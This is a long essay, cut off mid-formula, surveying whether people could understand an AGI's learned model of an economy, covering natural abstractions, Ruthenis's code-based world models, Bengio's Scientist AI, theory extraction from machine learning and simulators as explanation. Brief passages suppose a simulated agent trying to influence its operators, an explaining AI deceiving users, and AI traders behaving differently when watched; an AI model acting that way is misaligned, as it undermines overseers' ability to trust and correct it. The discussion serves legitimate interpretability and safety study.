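
Wentworth argues that science couldn't work as well as it does unless short summaries were common. The speed of a sled, for example, depends on perhaps a dozen of the billions of variables that someone could measure. One critic replies that the social sciences are an exception, and that even people, whose brains are nearly alike, form different concepts in different cultures and academic fields. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and an AGI might likewise have economic concepts that nobody has thought of yet. Wentworth answers that minds with different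 needs choose different concepts, but from a common set of clearly distinct ones. If he is right, people could learn an AGI's new concept from examples, much as children now learn zero.

Neural networks often develop similar representations, but current ones all learn from human writing, photographs and code, so the similarity may come from the data. It would still suggest that people could understand a model that had learned economics from human writing, but it would be weaker evidence about a model that had learned from billions of payment records. Wentworth proposed testing the hypothesis by simulating a system in detail, computing which information about one part reaches distant parts, and checking whether people recognise it as one of their own concepts. An agent-based model of an economy would suit this test, because its programmers can see every detail.

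### Reading only the world model

Beren, the commenter who wanted to read an AGI's planner and goals, was willing to ignore its world model. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes the reverse. It argues that the world model is the easiest part to read because many other parts of the AI have to use it. A planner choosing a shipping route and a habit of selling when prices fall both need the concept of a price, and neither could use it if its format kept changing. The concepts should therefore share a format, as the files on a computer do. Researchers who worked out the format could read all the concepts together, instead of identifying millions of features one by one.

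Evidence from real systems is mostly against this view, as the post acknowledges. Researchers used an editing method called ROME to change a language model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked about the tower, the model answered as if it were in Rome, but when they asked about Rome, the model didn't mention the tower. If the model had kept all its facts about Rome in one place, the edit would have changed both answers. An economic model with the same defect might use one interest rate for questions about mortgages and another for questions about banks.

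The post attributes the result partly to poor tools and partly to the models' limited ability. It argues that more capable systems will need a single world model because anything may affect anything else. For example, an AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them does better if it notices that the argument is distracting them. This seems plausible, but such a closely connected world model would also be hard to divide into parts, which was Wei Dai's worry.

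The post also distinguishes a store of concepts from an engine that runs simulations with them. A person who wonders how a market will react to an unusual event may start with the concept of a market, move down to the concept of a trader, imagine a few traders, and work out how they would affect each other. The arguments about a common format apply mainly to the concepts. The post expresses less confidence that people could follow the simulations, which an economist would most need to follow when the result depends on thousands of traders adapting to each other.

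Several commenters were also more cautious about the concepts. One noted that even a strong version of Wentworth's hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural form, that the AI learned accurately, and that people can understand. Trees and dogs probably meet these conditions. Another commenter expected an AI to hold several rough copies of a human concept, each with a different weight, depending on how it was trained. This could easily happen with an economy, because one can group the same people by region, industry or income, and no grouping can be worked out from the others.

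### A world model written as code

In *Research Agenda* (2025), the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes an automatic process that takes in data and produces a world model in a language people can already read, such as the programming language Python. This would avoid the need to decode networks. As evidence that it is possible, he says people already do something similar. We understand the economy through actors and forces, and each of those through its own parts. To predict how a recession will affect one corporation, we consider the state of the whole economy and then work down to that corporation, without modelling all the others. Each step is simple enough to fit in a person's working memory.

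The process would find these steps by compressing the data, much as the price rule compresses a long record of the growers' prices. If 500 crops all followed a cobweb rule, a very short description of a century of their prices would state the rule once, then list two numbers and a starting price for each crop. A program that searched for the shortest description would therefore discover the cobweb model. If the program measured length in Python code, a large neural network would be a poor description, because every parameter would add to the length.

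If Python isn't the best language for describing an economy, the program would define new terms in Python and write the model in those. Ruthenis expects the shortest definitions to build on each other in small steps, so a reader could pick any part of the model, trace its terms back to familiar ones, and then work forwards again. He compares the effort to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which would be hard, though people do both.

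Ruthenis also answers the argument from failed expert systems. He thinks that revising rules step by step was a bad way to search for a good set, but that a search using neural networks can still produce a set of rules.

One commenter cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg that more capable predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis replied that complex things can be easy to use. Nobody could hold all of Wikipedia in their head, but readers find the article they want and ignore the rest. The comparison works less well for an economy. Editing Wikipedia's article on steel doesn't change its article on wheat, but a rise in the price of steel makes tractors more expensive, and eventually wheat.

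Another commenter, on a second copy of *Research Agenda*, pointed out that some Python programs are very hard to understand, and that making a program shorter can make it harder. Ruthenis agreed that he was partly relying on the universe being understandable. He also argues that translating a model into Python adds only a fixed computing overhead, because any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other through an interpreter. But an interpreter only makes the program run, and Python code that loads a trillion unlabelled parameters and multiplies them is still unreadable. The readability would have to come from the compression.

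At least one commenter in the same thread doubted that people can read even their own world models. We use grammar correctly without being able to state its rules, and experienced scientists often can't explain their sense of which projects will work. Ruthenis answered that everything people consciously know, including all of science and technology, is already in a form they can interpret, and that understanding a superhuman world model that well would give them a great deal of new knowledge. The commenter agreed, but thought that wouldn't be enough to compete with AI built in the ordinary way. Their wild guess was that a GPT-10 whose world model people could read this well would be about as useful as GPT-6.

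Losing four generations of ability would be serious for Ruthenis, who wants a tool powerful enough to protect people from dangerous AI. It would matter less to an economist, because a readable model that forecast much less well than the best AI might still be better than any theory economists have now. However, no measurements support the guess of four generations, and a "generation" isn't a fixed amount of ability.

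Modelling an economy also raises a safety problem for this proposal. A model of the world has to include the agents in it, and a commenter worried that a simulated agent might realise it was in a simulation and try to influence the people running it. Ruthenis's simplest precaution is to leave agents out of the data, for example by modelling only biology or physics. That is impossible for an economy, because it consists of agents. He hopes that a model built from abstractions would approximate such agents rather than simulate them in detail.

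Nobody has built the system. Ruthenis divides the work into learning an abstraction from suitable data, recognising a known abstraction in an unfamiliar form, and sorting raw data so that the first task becomes possible. He considers the theory of the first task well developed, has a concept but no formal account of the second, and calls the third "basically greenfield". The first and third tasks also depend on each other, since learning abstractions requires sorted data and sorting the data requires abstractions. On a funding site, Ruthenis says the core idea itself could fail, because there may be no easily specified process that recovers an interpretable model of the world.

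### Scientist AI

Researchers in a larger effort also hope that short theories will be readable. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question.

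The world model is Bayesian, which means that it spreads its belief over many theories and revises the weights as data arrives. Before seeing any data, it gives less weight to longer theories, and the weight halves with each additional bit of length:

```
weight of a theory  ∝  2^(−length in bits)  ×  probability of the data if the theory is true
```

A longer theory can outweigh a shorter one only if its predictions are better by enough to make up for the extra length. Suppose one theory of the growers' market takes 40 bits to write down and another takes 60. If they fit the price record equally well, the shorter theory gets about a million times (2^20) as much weight. But if the longer theory gives each season's actual price twice the probability that the shorter one does, the two have equal weight after 20 seasons, and after 30 the longer theory has about a thousand times as much.

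Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour sparse causal models, in which each variable has only a few direct causes. The theories would consist of statements in ordinary or formal language, and a large table of unexplained numbers would be a last resort because of its length. They point out that human science has developed in this way too. But a theory's length depends on the language it is written in. For example, some theories are much shorter in a language that has a single word for "bank run". Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose the language.

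Keeping several theories would be useful when the data fit more than one. Two of the earlier crop markets, for example, had identical price records but would respond differently to a government food reserve. An ordinary forecaster might settle on either one without indicating any doubt. A good Bayesian system would report that both were possible, and a person who read the two theories would see that they differed in how strongly buyers and growers respond to prices. The government could then look for data on those responses.

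The inference machine would be a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues expect its quick answers to remain largely unreadable. They compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition where a stream will go. Similarly, playing Go well takes a large network even though the rules fit on one page of code. In an economy, people might be able to read the rules for how households and firms behave and still depend on the inference machine to work out what happens when a million of them interact. Users could ask for increasingly detailed reasons for an answer, if that part of the design works.

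Limited computing power may also lead to less detailed theories. The equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but nobody can solve them for most large molecules, so chemists use rougher theories that need less calculation. Similarly, a Scientist AI might use a theory of interest rates and total spending instead of one that follows every household. Economists would find such a theory familiar, but it would hold only within a limited range of conditions.

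When Bengio and colleagues made the proposal, researchers had used these methods to generate causal models only in narrow domains, where the theories were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI systems. Since then, the main published advance has been theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that under certain assumptions training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Before training, the system would convert its sources into statements that separate what someone claimed from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would record only that the company said so. This distinction could matter a lot in economics, where firms and governments often have reasons to sound confident. The 2026 design lists what the conversion must achieve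 but doesn't include a finished algorithm for it.

The newer design also includes an Explainer, which suggests statements relevant to a question. The predictor judges how likely they are and averages over them to get its answer, so the statements are part of the calculation rather than added afterwards. The system can show them to the user, but this would explain one answer at a time, not provide a theory of the whole economy. The predictor can also answer without the Explainer.

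LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, first wants to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. The idea that compact theories will be readable has therefore had little testing on anything as complicated as an economy.

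### How economists turn predictions into theories

Economists have begun extracting theories from machine learning on a smaller scale. Algorithms now predict some kinds of economic behaviour better than standard models do. In her survey *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), Annie Liang argues that theories are still worth having, because a model that only predicts which countries will escape poverty is less useful to a government than one that explains how they do it. The survey describes ways of using algorithms to find where a theory fails and then improve it.

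Drew Fudenberg and Liang drew a readable account from an algorithm in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (2019), a study of how people play simple games for the first time. In a standard theory, a player assumes the opponent will choose at random and picks the option with the highest average payoff. Suppose one option pays 90, 10 or 20, depending on what the opponent does, and another pays 40, 38 or 39. The averages are 40 and 39, so the theory predicts the first option. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm on past experiments and examined the games that it predicted correctly and the theory did not. In those games, people tended to give up a little average payoff for a less variable one. The researchers added a single parameter for dislike of risk to the theory, which improved its predictions and let them express the pattern without the algorithm.

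In that study, the researchers spotted the pattern themselves. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2024) develops a procedure for cases where the pattern is harder to see. It examines how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whom to jail before trial. An algorithm given only the pixels of a defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions, but its parameters did not reveal which features of the faces it used.

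Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore used a second network, which generates realistic faces, to change a face gradually until the first algorithm predicted a higher or lower chance of jail. They showed people pairs of these images and asked what was different. People said one face looked better groomed. The researchers then generated new pairs that differed in other ways, and people named a second feature, which the researchers called "heavy-faced". Judges were less likely to jail defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. The pattern was not explained by race, other demographic facts, or the facial features psychologists had already studied.

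In this case, people learned something from a black box and put it into words that others could test, although the two facial features left part of the algorithm's predictive power unexplained. The method may be harder to apply to an economic model, because people are very good at comparing faces but few would notice the important difference between two tables of bank balances. A similar procedure might generate pairs of simulated economies that differed only in the features that most affected the AI's predictions, and ask economists to describe the difference. That would give them a candidate variable, but they would still need to check that it was a cause.

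### Having the AI teach

An AGI could help with the search for words. In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim, John Hewitt and colleagues propose that a language model should explain itself through conversation. It would work out what the user already knows, choose explanations to suit, and adjust them when the user misunderstood. An economist might predict the effects of a tax rise, and the AI could look for where her reasoning departed from its model.

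The paper is a proposal, and it acknowledges the method's drawbacks. A conversation gives a less complete picture than inspecting the network, and it isn't a safe method if the AI may be trying to deceive people. Success is also hard to measure, because the person's responses are part of the process. Two economists could have different conversations with the same AI and come away with different ideas of how it works. The best evidence that people can learn new concepts from a machine comes from chess, where grandmasters have studied positions chosen to illustrate concepts from a chess program.

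The AI's concept may have no name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim suggest coining one. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and use examples of the concept to train only the numbers that represent that word. People can then use the word in their instructions. In early tests, new words let the researchers control the length and variety of the model's answers. People already had both concepts, so the tests showed that the method can attach a word to a concept, but not that it can find an unfamiliar one.

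In later work, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Kim and colleagues asked models to describe what their new words meant, then checked each description by putting it in place of the word and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. Some descriptions passed even though they seemed to people unrelated to the concept. An AGI could give an economist a definition that worked perfectly as an instruction to the AGI but taught her nothing about the economy. She would need to use the word herself, on cases the AGI hadn't shown her, to find out whether she had learned it.

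## The view that a causal model people can run is explanation enough

A finance minister might want to know what a housing subsidy would do to rents. She could ask an economist to explain the housing market. If an AGI had a good model of the economy, she could also have someone run it with and without the subsidy and compare the rents. People who hold the third view think that a model she can use this way explains the market to her, even if nobody can state its mechanism.

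On this view, a model can serve as an explanation only if it is causal and gives the right answers for the interventions people care about, including ones no government has tried. People also need to choose the interventions themselves, since an AI that picked which runs to show could mislead them. They would then have a usable explanation of the economy, though they wouldn't understand the AI any better.

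### Explaining by answering what-if questions

The philosophical case for this view comes from Jim Woodward. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997), he argues that to explain something is to give information that answers a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. He considers this both necessary and sufficient. His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

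```
E = λ / (2π ε₀ r)
```

Here λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. Physicists can also use the law behind this formula to work out the field if someone bends the wire into a circle. They can also tell what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

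A falling barometer lets people predict a storm, but turning its dial won't cause one. Woodward therefore counts only changes that come from an intervention. When someone changes X to test whether it affects Y, the intervention must be the only reason X changed, it may affect Y only through X, and it must not be correlated with Y's other causes.

The effects of real economic policies are often hard to isolate. A central bank usually raises interest rates because it expects inflation, so the rise is correlated with other causes of inflation. The announcement may also frighten households into spending less before any loan has become more expensive. In a simulator, a person can raise the rate regardless of expected inflation and leave out the announcement. This is a big advantage of running a model, but the results show only what affects what in the simulated economy.

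Woodward also requires the relation in an explanation to be invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions. Even if all the coins in his pocket are dimes, that generalization isn't invariant, because putting a penny there wouldn't turn it into a dime. An invariant relation doesn't have to be a law of nature. That suits economics, where a link between interest rates and borrowing might hold for ordinary changes in the rate but fail during a bank run.

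Applying Woodward's account to a simulator that nobody can read is a stretch, because his example is a formula that fits on one line. His definition doesn't rule this out, but the formula for the wire covers every charge and distance, whereas each run of a simulator shows what happens in only one case.

Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that, on early versions of this account, the high-level explanations biologists and social scientists give are no better than fine-grained physical ones. This supports the third view, because it means a simulator's size doesn't make it a worse explanation. But it is also a reason to doubt the account's standard for explanation. The ratio of the two slopes seems to explain the growers' market better than a simulation that tracks the fertiliser on every field, even if both give the right price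 after a tax. If so, people want more from an explanation than correct answers.

### Explaining by growing the pattern

Agent-based modellers have a related idea called generative explanation. Epstein (1999) argues in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* that explaining how a social pattern arose means showing how many different people, each following simple rules and dealing mostly with their neighbours, could have produced it. Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." To grow a pattern, the modeller gives simulated agents such rules and sees whether the pattern appears.

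The word "emergence" limits the claim. Epstein accepts that proving something is an equilibrium can explain why it lasts, but not how it came about. In the market with strong growers, a price of 18 would last forever once reached. But a market that starts at 20 moves further from 18 every season, so an economist who proved only that 18 is the equilibrium would have explained a price the market never reaches. Understanding Society's *ABM fundamentalism* (2016) quotes a shorter motto, "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", which drops this limit and is harder to defend.

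A simulation can also be informative when it fails to reproduce a pattern. Epstein and several archaeologists and modellers simulated the households of Long House Valley in Arizona from the year 800 to about 1300, when the Anasazi disappeared from the valley. They used reconstructions of the water table, drought and potential maize harvest for every hectare and year. The simulated population rose and fell with the environment, much as the real one did, and dropped sharply around 1300, but it didn't vanish. One interpretation is that the valley could still have fed some people, who left for institutional or cultural reasons. But the simulation generally produced too many people, so it may have overestimated how many the valley could feed.

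The researchers could draw this conclusion because they knew what they had put into the model. Its rules covered food and farming but not religion or politics, so religion and politics were reasonable places to look for what was missing. But if an AGI's learned model failed to reproduce an event, nobody could tell what it had left out just by inspecting it.

### How to question a simulator

In an interview with Thought Economics, the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer describes how borrowing can cause a market crash. Investors borrow to buy an asset. When its price drops, lenders ask for some of their money back, so the investors sell, which lowers the price further and leads to more selling. Trend followers, who bet that prices will keep moving in the same direction, can also amplify small changes.

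An invented market of this kind shows how someone could get an explanation from a simulator. Bad news lowers the price from 100 to 96. In each later round, selling by indebted investors lowers the price by 50% of the previous round's fall, and selling by trend followers lowers it by another 30% of that fall. The price falls by 4, then 3.2, then 2.56, and so on, for a total of 20. Suppose the user doesn't know any of these rules and can only run the simulator.

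She first runs the simulation without the bad news, and the price stays at 100. Then she adds the news, changes nothing else, and gets a final price of 80. The difference of 20 is the effect of the news. If the simulator uses random numbers, for example to decide which households lose their jobs, both runs should use the same ones so that luck doesn't account for the difference. She should also repeat the pair of runs with many sets of random numbers. In a chaotic market, she would compare averages over many runs rather than the price on a particular day.

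Next, she switches mechanisms off.

| Mechanisms running | Total fall in price |
|---|---|
| Forced selling and trend following | 20 |
| Forced selling only | 8 |
| Trend following only | 5.7 |
| Neither | 4 |

The fall is 14.3 smaller without forced selling and 12 smaller without trend following, but the two together add only 16 to the direct effect of the news. The reductions overlap because each mechanism strengthens the other, so neither reduction measures its mechanism's share of the crash. The user has learned how much each ban would help on its own, which is what a regulator would want to know.

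Finally, she varies one setting over a wide range. If the response of indebted investors rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the fall doubles to 40. At 0.7, the selling never dies out. She has found a tipping point without seeing the formula that produces it:

```
total fall  =  4 / (1 − forced selling − trend following)
```

Switching a mechanism off is easy when a programmer has written it as a separate piece of code. A network that had learned this market would have no separate code for forced selling, so someone would first have to find out which of its parts produced it. But the user could still forbid borrowing in the simulated economy. She would be changing a rule of the market instead of a part of the network, and would learn much the same thing.

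Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who chairs the investment firm Capital Fund Management, recommends experiments like these for whole economies. In *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents*, he argues that economists should use agent-based models to find out which scenarios are plausible and how they come about, but should not take the exact numbers at face value. In the invented market, the price falls by 40 if investors' response is 0.6 and by 80 if it is 0.65, and nobody could measure real investors precisely enough to tell these apart. It is therefore safer to conclude that a tipping point exists than to predict the size of a crash.

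Bouchaud also thinks that experimenting with simulated economies trains people's intuition, as laboratory work does for physicists. This suggests that understanding could be a form of control. Someone who has practised until she can start or prevent a simulated crash at will, and can predict which changes will do it, understands the simulated market in a practical sense even if she can't derive anything. Experiments on users could test whether practice gives people this ability, but Bouchaud doesn't cite any.

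Some institutions already use such models. Farmer says that the Bank of Canada runs one that covers the whole economy alongside its other models, and he guesses that at least eight central banks have agent-based models of housing markets. He also believes that if governments had fed their data on who owned what into a simulator and asked what would happen if everybody bought mortgage-backed securities, they would quite easily have seen the financial crisis coming. That is easier to say in hindsight, because before the crisis somebody would have had to think of asking about that security.

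People learn from a simulator only about the scenarios they run. Anyone who reads the formula for the crash can see that trend following matters, but someone using the simulator might never think to test it. Testing every combination of policies isn't practical, because even 30 on-or-off policies make more than a billion combinations. Computers could search these for surprising results, and Bouchaud reports that experiments do turn up scenarios that people would hardly have imagined. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as surprising.

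### Simulators too large for one person

Byrnes argued that nobody could read a model with billions of unlabelled parts. Tan Zhi Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, replied that people already build and use models too complex for any one person to understand, such as GLEAMviz, Unity and RenderMan, which Pixar uses to simulate how light forms an image. A health official can use GLEAMviz to simulate an epidemic without having read most of its code.

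All three are programs that people wrote. Xuan didn't expect ordinary deep learning to produce anything useful that was as interpretable. Xuan had more hope for systems that search for a program within a space that people designed. One such system describes a series of measurements as a combination of simple ingredients, such as a trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden break. People can read whatever it finds because they chose the ingredients. Xuan also thought language models could help name the variables. Byrnes accepted that this worked for small problems, but thought a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated.

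Farmer makes a similar distinction. When the world changes a lot, he has more hope for agent-based models than for machine learning, because modellers build causal mechanisms into agent-based models, while machine-learning models learn from past data. His argument supports simulators that people build, but it doesn't extend to one that an AGI has learned from data unless training happens to produce the right causal mechanisms.

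Xuan's examples also meet Brunnermeier's standard for collective understanding, which requires at least one trusted person to understand each part. Every part of GLEAMviz has a programmer who understands it. Nobody understands the parts of a learned network that way, so people's success with large simulators supports the third view less than it seems to. An AGI could partly address this by writing an economic simulator in ordinary, well-labelled code, but that program might differ from the model the AGI itself relied on.

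### A plan for building simulated economies

*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a blueprint for economic world models. At every step, each agent updates its beliefs, chooses an action, and gains or loses money and goods. The agents' combined actions set new market prices, and the rules of the economy may change as well. For example, if a government taxed growers, they would expect to earn less and then plant less, and the smaller harvest would raise the price of their crop.

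The design lets a user do all this with a few commands. In one example, she creates a currency market with 1,000 households, 20 firms and 5 banks, starts it, collects all the agents' decisions, and moves the market forward one step. She also fixes the random draws with a seed number, so she could run the same market again with one thing changed.

Han and colleagues arrange such systems in six levels of capability:

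| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Agents follow fixed rules |
| 2 | Agents adjust their rules, for example by trial and error |
| 3 | Agents are language models with beliefs and memories |
| 4 | Agents acquire lasting new skills and strategies |
| 5 | Laws, contracts and market rules change in response to the agents |
| 6 | New data from the real economy correct the model while it runs |

They then searched for existing systems in papers from 1950 to April 2026. Of 7,836 candidates, 737 qualified, most of them at the first three levels. Level 5 was very rare and level 6 almost absent. Language models did most of the sorting, and the researchers checked doubtful cases by hand, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

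The simulators become harder to interpret at higher levels. In an earlier version of the blueprint, Han and colleagues call level 1 transparent and interpretable but inflexible. At level 3, every household is a language model whose parameters nobody can interpret. By level 6, incoming data keep altering the simulator, so what a minister learned from it in March may no longer be true of the version running in June. If realism requires the higher levels, people will increasingly rely on running the simulators rather than examining how they work.

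Interventions also become ambiguous at level 5. A minister might impose a tax in the simulation and find that the simulated parliament repeals it two years later. She can hold the tax fixed to learn what the tax itself does, or let parliament respond to learn what introducing the tax would lead to. Both are reasonable questions, but the answers could be very different.

Han and colleagues warn that a high level doesn't guarantee correct answers to what-if questions. They describe earlier research on a credit market in which borrowers start using language models to write their loan applications. The applications read differently, and lenders retrain their models on the new text. A simulator that left out this retraining could predict the wrong loans. To avoid such errors, a simulator has to retrain its learned parts on the data that the imagined change would produce. Nobody has observed those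 data, so the simulator has to generate them.

### When nobody can follow the steps

The best-known objection is epistemic opacity, a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. He calls a process essentially opaque to a person at a given time if, because of the kind of being they are, they can't know all of its epistemically relevant elements (quoted in Ratti 2026, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*). Humphreys first applied the idea to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check, and later to neural networks, which also construct their own representations.

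How much this kind of opacity matters depends largely on which elements are relevant. Nobody could check a million seasons of the growers' market by hand, but the ratio of the slopes makes that unnecessary. The opacity matters most when no such shortcut exists. Short equations can be opaque too, as with the two for growers who switch between forecasts, which fit on one line each but have consequences that mathematicians rely partly on computers to find.

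A more worrying kind of opacity is not knowing why a model succeeds or fails. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who calls climate models opaque to some degree because modellers don't always know which features account for their successes and failures. Suppose a simulator has correctly predicted the effects of five tax changes and nobody knows why. Then nobody can say whether it will work for a sixth, much larger change. An economist who uses an equation because it has always forecast well has the same problem.

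Doboszewski and Elder nevertheless argue that scientists can establish that a method is reliable without opening the black box, just as people can trust a microscope without knowing how it works. They study the teams who turn sparse signals from radio telescopes into pictures of black holes. They would accept machine learning for this work if other methods provided independent checks on the results. They are more concerned about existing simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which they consider opaque in Winsberg's sense. Machine learning methods that depend on these simulations would have the same problems. Likewise, an AI that learned economics from other people's simulated economies could perfectly reproduce the mistakes in those simulations.

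Independent checks are harder to find for an economy, because a country has only one history and many policies have few precedents. Economists can still test parts of a simulator, for example by comparing its prediction with what happened after one region raised its minimum wage. Passing such tests makes the simulator more trustworthy, but reliability alone doesn't make it an explanation, since a barometer can reliably predict the weather without explaining it. On Woodward's account, the simulator would also have to correctly predict the effects of a range of interventions.

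Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about whether scientists can stay in control of research that uses machine learning. He separates two conditions for control, both of which can be met to different degrees. Tracking requires that a tool's behaviour fit the standards scientists in the field accept, and tracing requires that at least one scientist can follow how the tool reached a result. A learned model of an economy might do well on tracking, for example by always making one person's spending equal to another's income, but almost completely fail on tracing.

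Failures of tracking can be hard to notice. Ratti describes a network that might diagnose cancer from medical scans by using non-medical information in the image. It would score well as long as new scans carried the same information. A doctor who suspected this could remove the information and see whether the diagnosis changed. Interventions can therefore expose a bad mechanism that nobody can read, but somebody has to suspect it first.

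People may also fail to understand why training produced a particular network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) traces this to feedback during training and to training's sensitivity to the starting parameters and the data. Stein and Raidl think some of this opacity may be impossible to remove, because these features are basic to how networks learn. A minister asking about a tax doesn't need to know how the parameters developed, but two networks that started from different random numbers and learned from the same records might disagree about a tax that no country has tried. Comparing the answers of several trained networks would be worthwhile, because disagreement would show which questions the data leave open. Agreement would be less informative, since the networks could all make the same mistake.

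### Why economists prefer derivations

*Simulating understanding*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, discusses why economics has so few simulations that people can play with. A favourite exception is the MONIAC, a 1949 machine that represented the British economy as water flowing through transparent tubes. One explanation quoted in the post is that economists think of understanding as deriving results from basic axioms, and simulation doesn't fit this idea.

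Epstein replies that a program's output follows from its code and starting values as strictly as a theorem follows from axioms. He calls even a thousand runs with different random numbers "a distribution of theorems". So a simulation does derive its results, but they are very narrow. One run of the growers' market proves something about a single starting price and a single pair of slopes, whereas the algebra covers them all.

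This objection counts more against simulators than against equations only if somebody can solve the equations. For a market of thousands of traders who adapt to each other, the equations that economists can solve leave most of the traders out. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Part II* (2025), an economist with a decade of experience in agent-based modelling says an advantage of the method is that a modeller doesn't have to reduce a population to its averages or to three types of people.

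*Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022), an earlier piece by the same economist, points out that economists expect theories to make testable predictions, and that agent-based models don't always produce tidy ones. A list of plausible scenarios is hard to prove wrong, because almost any outcome may be on it. The growers' ratio, by contrast, implies that the swings must die down if buyers respond to price more strongly than growers do, and one such market where the swings persisted would refute it.

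The Strange Loop Canon post describes a simulated society that took about an hour to build, with more or less random numbers for wealth, education and jobs. Running it led to an idea about how inequality depends on the growth of wealth relative to income. The idea may be right, but it came before any evidence that the simulation resembled a real society. Derivations are attractive partly because they force people to state their assumptions, and a simulator that is fun to use makes those assumptions easy to forget.

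### Different mechanisms, the same pattern

Growing a pattern in a simulation shows one way it could have come about, which may not be how it did. Epstein acknowledges this and calls a set of rules that produces the pattern only a candidate explanation. He gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern, but not in the way a real fern grows. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, later a piece of root, and then returns to the tip.

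In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), Epstein reverses the usual method of designing agents and seeing what they produce. The modeller starts with a pattern and has a computer evolve agents that generate it. This search could find several sets of rules that produce the same pattern. Training a network on economic records is similar in that it keeps any parameters that reproduce the records, whether or not the real economy works that way.

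Equations have the same weakness. Two of the earlier crop markets had identical price records, even though buyers and growers in one responded twice as strongly to prices as those in the other.

Someone who holds the third view might say that the wrong mechanism does no harm if it gives the right answers. It does give the right answer for some policies. The tax of 6 on growers, for example, would bring the price to 32 in both markets. The two prices would match for a tax of any size, because its effect on the price depends only on the ratio of the slopes. A minister who used the model of the wrong market would therefore predict the price correctly for every such tax. She might then trust the model enough to ask about the food reserve of 18 units, and its answer would be off by 3.

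So a model's correct answers about one kind of intervention may be no evidence that it is right about another. Epstein's remedy is to study the individuals, perhaps in a psychology laboratory, to find out which rules they really follow. In the crop markets, researchers would only need to measure how much less people buy when the price rises by 1. That works for equations and for simulators with labelled buyers. With a network, they would have to get its prediction for the same experiment and compare it with the measured result, which tests the prediction but doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

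### Scenarios and predictions

Brunnermeier deliberately sets a higher standard than Woodward. He requires that answers to what-if questions be correct and that they stay the same under any correct, more detailed account of the parts. In practice, the two standards may not differ much. If a simulator were right about every intervention in some class, a correct, more detailed account could hardly contradict it. The standards differ more for someone who has seen only a few correct answers and wants to know whether the next will be correct. Neither standard explicitly requires a person to read the model.

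He also explains why economists may not be able to rely on their usual answer to the Lucas critique. When a relation breaks down because people respond to a new policy, economists look for something more basic that stays the same, such as what people want and can afford. They can recognise it because they think about the world much as the people they study do. If AI systems do much of the trading, their aims will be encoded in parameters that nobody can interpret, and their behaviour may change with retraining, new instructions or the expectation of being watched. This problem affects equations on paper as much as simulators.

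In some ways, this strengthens the case for agent-based models, which don't have to assume that every trader interprets information the same way. Brunnermeier mentions a simulated stock market from 1997 in which traders kept revising their forecasting rules and temporary bubbles and crashes could occur. A modeller could put a real AI trader into such a market as a black box. But the results might change with the next version of the AI or a different prompt, so the modeller still wouldn't know how such traders would respond to a new policy. Brunnermeier therefore recommends agent-based models for exploring scenarios and for stress tests, but doesn't consider them a solution to asymmetric understanding.

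Bouchaud wants to use them in much the same way, which is enough for some purposes. A regulator testing a bank needs a varied set of plausible crashes, and can require the bank to survive all of them without knowing which is most likely. The minister with the housing subsidy has a harder problem, because she needs to know roughly how much rents would rise in her own country. She can learn that from a simulator only if the causes it models are close enough to the real ones.

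## Is there a short account of an economy to be found?

The minister would hardly need a simulator if one page of rules covered everything that anyone could predict about her economy. She could read that page no matter how many parameters an AGI had used to store the same knowledge, but she couldn't read rules that filled a library. People who expect to read an AGI's model are assuming that the rules would be closer in length to a page.

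Unpredictable things can have short accounts. Nobody can forecast the next flip of a fair coin, but "heads half the time" is all there is to know about it. Similarly, a short theory of the economy could forecast badly and still leave nothing out. To find out, we would have to compare its forecasts with the best possible ones, which may also be imperfect.

### Scoring theories against the best possible forecast

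Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, turn this comparison into a number:

```
               error of a naive guess − error of the theory
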